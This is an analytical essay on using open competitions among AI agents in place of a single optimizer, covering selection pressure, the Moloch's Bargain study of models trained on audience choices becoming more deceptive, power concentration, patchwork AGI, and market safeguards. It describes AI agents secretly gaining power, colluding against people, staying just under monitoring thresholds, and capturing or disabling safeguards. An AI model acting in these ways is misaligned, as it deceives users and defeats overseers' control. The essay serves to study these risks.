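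A sponsor can weaken the selection by drawing the winner at random from the top tenth of the entries. The winner is then at most ten times as likely to have any given feature as an entry picked at random from the whole field. With 1,000 entries whose scores are independent and normally distributed, the winner would on average score about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 if the top entry won. That is a large loss of quality if the sponsor wants a better cake, but it may be worth accepting for a plan that nobody can check properly before carrying it out.

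### Whether selection is dangerous without an agent

*Selection vs Control*, an essay on an AI safety forum, separates two things that people call optimization. Selection means trying many options, evaluating each one, and keeping the best. Control means having only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies only once, so it has to use its sensors to correct its course on the way. The essay describes a one-time filter as a weak optimizer and natural selection, which repeats the process over many generations, as a much stronger one.

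The rule of a contest is a filter that compares only the entries people submit. It has no model of the world and no means of acting on it, so it can't hide a plan, copy itself or resist when the sponsor cancels the contest. An agent that looks for plans searches much more widely. *Agents are dangerous*, an essay on agent foundations, describes that search as limited only by the agent's model of the world.

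However, selection without a plan can still produce things that plan. Evolution did so, and engineers do so when they search for a program that controls a robot well. *Selection vs Control* adds that a controller can be badly misaligned without any internal planning, although it would not carry out a deliberate betrayal. Another forum essay, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, argues that the danger lies in optimization itself. A commenter objected that agency and optimization power are not independent under any reasonable definition of the two.

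For a sponsor, whether a competition removes the single optimizer depends mostly on what the contest selects. If it selects a proof or an arrangement of spheres, the sponsor gets only that object, however strong the selection. If it selects a business plan, the winning plan may include steps that nobody would have approved separately. If it selects an agent that will keep running, the sponsor may end up with the kind of system it wanted to avoid.

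### Entrants with goals of their own

Many entrants will be agents even when the sponsor wants only a finished product. Developing a drug takes many steps, and a system that keeps working towards a goal after a setback has a better chance than one that answers once. A prize also rewards owners for making their agents more capable, but not for making them easier to control.

Drexler replies that every task in an open agency has a limited time and budget. An agent with an open-ended goal may have reason to spend years secretly gaining power, but a task with a $500 budget and a Friday deadline leaves little room for that. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that AI services like those he describes need not seek power, but notes that there may be pressures toward power-seeking.

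A reader of Drexler's essay named one such pressure. Every part of the organization would benefit from a larger budget, so the organization could drift from its purpose even if each agent in it were mostly aligned. Another reader answered that people would stop using any model they caught deceiving them, and that a model would be unlikely to risk lying if 10 to 20 unfamiliar models were answering the same question. The first reader replied that this might keep the individual agents honest but did not show where the whole system was heading. The safeguard also multiplies the computation needed by about the number of models.

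Drexler's limits are weaker in an open competition because they apply to the task, not the entrant. When a contest ends, the same agent can enter another with its winnings, notes and contacts. If its owner has told it to win as much prize money as possible, its goal is open-ended even though each task is short.

The limits work best on things the sponsor runs itself. In Parameter Golf, for example, an entry was only a small model and its training code, so no matter which agent wrote it, the entry could do nothing after OpenAI had rerun it. A market that lets the winning agent act directly also has to limit the agent's money, tools and access to other systems.

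### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also change how entrants behave. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win customers, votes or attention. Some writers use the name Moloch for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

In the sales task, a model read a real product description and wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each with a different personality, commented on both pitches and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election task used candidates' biographies and simulated voters, and the social media task used news articles and simulated readers. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

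After the models were trained, GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results of the second version of the training. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
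| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric also became more common in the election task, rising from 27% to 30% of Qwen's messages and from 23% to 25% of Llama's. Some of the false claims were small. One social media post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

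The paper's abstract makes the trade look worse than the detailed results do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. Sales rose 6.3 points in the version that raised deception by 5.7%, and 5.9 points in the version that raised it by 14.0%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is also only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. This could be noise, since results ranged from 1.8% to 2.5% when the researchers repeated the check on the untrained model's pitches three times.

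The clearest harm was on the social media task, where Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, but Llama's fell on the same task. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated audiences described by age, education and income instead of by personality. On average, misleading sales claims still rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

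The researchers also tested one of the gains on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But people who see only two descriptions have little chance of noticing a false one, whereas real customers can return a product or read reviews. The study also had no control model that received similar training without the audience's choices, so it doesn't separate the effect of rewarding winners from that of further training in general.

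*Moloch's Bargain* is therefore moderate evidence that training on an audience's choices can make models less truthful, and weak evidence about the size of the effect in larger models. The selection was very mild, since choosing between two messages applies at most 0.19 nats of selection. The result probably depends on a judge that can't check what it reads, such as a buyer persuaded by a false claim about a watch case. A program that checks every step of a proof wouldn't accept an invalid one.

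### Entrants that keep winning

A competition may also start with many equal entrants and end with one. Suppose ten entrants start with $1,000 each. In each round, one of them wins another $1,000 and spends it on better models and data, which count towards its wealth. Nobody new enters.

If an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of the total wealth, its expected share never changes. Luck will make the entrants unequal, but in the long run there is only about a 2% chance that one of them holds more than half of the wealth. If the chance of winning is instead proportional to the square of an entrant's wealth, an entrant twice as rich as a rival is four times as likely to win, and one entrant will eventually win every round.

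A larger test helps the sponsor by making the result depend less on luck, but it also makes a small advantage more decisive, which allows one entrant to take over. Past winners may also benefit from data from earlier contests and a reputation that influences the judges.

Open entry is the natural remedy when a rich entrant dominates and stops improving, since a newcomer with a better method can beat it. The sponsor can help newcomers by hiding entrants' names from the judges, publishing the winning methods, and splitting the prize among several entries. None of this helps much if winning depends mainly on computing power, which newcomers would have to buy.

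Tomašev and colleagues want markets to prevent any agent, owner or group of agents from acquiring an outsized share of power and computing. They suggest taxing excessive accumulation and using social network analysis to find agents with unusual influence. A tax on computing is fairly easy to calculate if the market supplies the computers, but much harder to enforce on an entrant that uses computers elsewhere.

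### One dominant AI or many

An entrant could win every contest without controlling anything else. To become the single optimizer that people fear, it would have to turn its lead into lasting power before its rivals caught up. Whether it could depends heavily on how quickly AI systems improve.

Suppose all the competing AI systems double in capability at the same speed and the leader is three months ahead. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as the next system if doubling takes six months, and about 8,000 times as capable if it takes one week. Doubling every week would probably require AI systems to improve themselves without waiting months to train a successor or build a data centre. If each improvement is also harder to find than the last, a short lead is unlikely to become decisive. The leader could still try to sabotage its rivals' computers, and the outcome would then depend on whether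 attack or defence is easier.

Weaker systems can also unite against a strong one. An AI with 30% of the power could defeat any one of seven rivals with 10% each, but four of them together would outmatch it. States have often contained a powerful neighbour this way. But the same ability to cooperate would let the AIs collude against people, so a designer who makes collusion impossible may also remove this defence.

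If many AIs have similar strength, people can learn from one system's failure and correct the next, whereas they have to get a single dominant AI's goals right on the first attempt. A developer also loses much less by finishing second in the race to build an AI if no single system will dominate. One bad system may do limited harm as long as the others can contain it, much as most societies survive having some criminals.

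Competition may gradually favour AIs with worse goals. Suppose two AIs start at the same size. One reinvests everything it earns and grows by 20% a year, while the other gives a tenth of its earnings to people and grows by 18%. After 50 years the selfish AI is 2.3 times as large as the generous one, and after 200 years it is 29 times as large. Replacing the gifts with a 10% tax on both AIs would remove the generous one's disadvantage, but someone would have to be strong enough to collect the tax.

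A world with many AIs is less vulnerable to a single early mistake than a world with one, but more vulnerable to slow decline. In an open competition, the rules therefore matter more than the number of entrants, because they determine whether entrants lose their place for behaving well.

### Many entrants on one company's model

A contest can have hundreds of entrants and still depend on one company. Suppose 70 of 100 entrants build on a model from one supplier, 20 on a second model and 10 on a third. One can find the effective number of suppliers by squaring the shares, adding them up and dividing 1 by the sum:

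1 / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1.9

So the field has fewer than two effective suppliers, although it has 100 entrants.

The largest supplier could raise its price, change its model without notice or refuse to serve an entrant. If it runs the model on its own computers, it may also be able to read the entrants' prompts and learn their methods. It could then enter the contest itself with a stronger, unreleased model. A hidden flaw or goal in the shared model would appear in 70 entries.

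Tomašev and colleagues mention that a group of agents can benefit from being copies of one base model, because copies have fewer conflicting goals and can work together more easily. In a competition, however, this similarity removes some of the disagreement that would let entrants expose each other's mistakes.

A sponsor could ask entrants to name their base model and reserve part of the prize money for entries built on other models. It could also favour open-weight models, which entrants can run on their own computers, so no supplier can suddenly change or withdraw them. Neither measure would create a second strong model if only one existed. A sponsor that pays for weaker models to keep the field varied gives up quality for some independence, which is often a sensible trade for critics and reviewers.

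### Limited agents that add up to a general one

The group as a whole may also be dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of agents, none of which can do all those tasks alone. They call this a patchwork AGI.

One example is a financial report produced by four agents. The first divides up the work, the second finds news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, and the fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. If a network could combine its agents' work like this across enough kinds of task, it would be general even though no single agent in it was.

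This makes it less reassuring that, as Drexler points out, a group of rational agents need not have a joint goal. Some groups do have one. Tomašev and colleagues compare such networks to companies, which can pursue aims that differ from those of their employees. Agents could reach a joint goal by colluding, but ordinary trade and delegation may be enough.

A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognize because nobody would have built it as a product or tested it before release. It could develop slowly as agents gained skills, or suddenly when somebody introduced a better program for assigning work. It might hire people for jobs that agents couldn't do, while choosing the goals itself. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also propose four layers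 of protection, some of which would make a competition less open.

| Layer | Examples | Consequence for open entry |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the market | Deposits, automatic halts, fees for burdening other agents | Poor entrants may be unable to pay |
| Standards for each agent | Resistance to attacks, reliable shutdown, containment | Entrants need approval first |
| Monitoring | Human overseers, searches for powerful clusters, alarms with secret thresholds | Some rules are no longer public |
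| Law and regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Owners can't remain anonymous |

The fees would make agents pay for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with 95% redundant text makes every later search slower and less accurate, so it would pay more than one that adds something new. Automatic halts, like those on a stock exchange, would stop trading when, for instance, the number of transactions suddenly jumps.

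The secret thresholds conflict most directly with Buterin's idea of credible neutrality, because neither the agents nor the public can verify that the sponsor applies a secret limit equally. But if agents know that 1,000 transactions a minute will trigger an alarm, they can make 999. A possible compromise is to keep the threshold secret while it is in use and publish it afterwards, along with a record of every intervention.

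Several layers provide strong protection only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous cases, only 0.01% get past all four. But if the agents, the monitors and the AI judges share a base model, one weakness may make several layers fail at once. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures aren't fully developed yet, and that human overseers may be unable to keep up with the volume of transactions. Nobody has tested the measures in combination, so the proposal is best read as a list of what a safe market would need.

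### Who writes the score

Even a perfectly competitive field works towards whatever the sponsor rewards. Better entrants produce results that follow the score more closely, so improving the field increases the sponsor's power. A sponsor that wants something harmful can get much of what an obedient single optimizer would provide by running a competition, without building such an optimizer.

Open entry also weakens a traditional limit on such a sponsor, that people may refuse to do the work. If a sponsor asks one agent to design an illegal surveillance system and the agent has a 95% chance of refusing, the request will probably fail. If the sponsor instead offers a prize to 100 such agents that decide independently, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will accept. An open contest partly offsets this by making the request visible to everyone, including the authorities, but that helps less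 when a harmful aim is legal and doesn't look suspicious.

The power to change the score is greater still. Suppose the café owner's judges give each cake separate marks for taste and appearance.

| Cake | Taste | Appearance | Wins if taste counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 9 | 5 | More than 60% |
| Chocolate | 7 | 8 | Between 50% and 60% |
| Carrot | 5 | 10 | Less than 50% |

If the owner announces the weights before anyone bakes, she decides which qualities matter but can't easily choose the winner. If she sets them after seeing the marks, she can give the prize to any of the three bakers and still claim to have followed a formula. A sponsor has the same power if, once the entries are in, it can choose among several scoring formulas or replace its jury.

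Fixing the rules in advance removes the second power, but it also prevents the sponsor from correcting a score that entrants have learned to game. A reasonable middle course is to apply changes only to later rounds, and to cancel a round with a seriously flawed score instead of rescoring it. Entrants would lose some work, so the sponsor should compensate them. Otherwise, it could cancel rounds to get rid of winners it didn't like.

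Another possibility is to divide the sponsor's powers. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a foundation with its own cryptocurrency, proposes that separate bodies write the rules, carry out the work and judge the results. This prevents the body that writes the rules from also judging the results, but whoever appoints the three bodies may still control all of them.

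Any institution that enforces the rules also becomes worth capturing. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take over the central parts of a market and disable its safeguards or turn them against others. The most likely targets in a competition are the scoring program, the list of approved entrants and the account that holds the prize money. Requiring several independent parties to approve any change to these would make capture harder but also slow urgent repairs.

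The strongest limit on a sponsor is probably other sponsors. If ten foundations run separate contests with different scores, entrants can leave one that keeps changing its rules, and a mistake in one score affects only part of the work. This protection requires the foundations to have separate money and judgement. If all ten adopted the same popular benchmark or depended on the same donor, they would steer entrants in the same direction.
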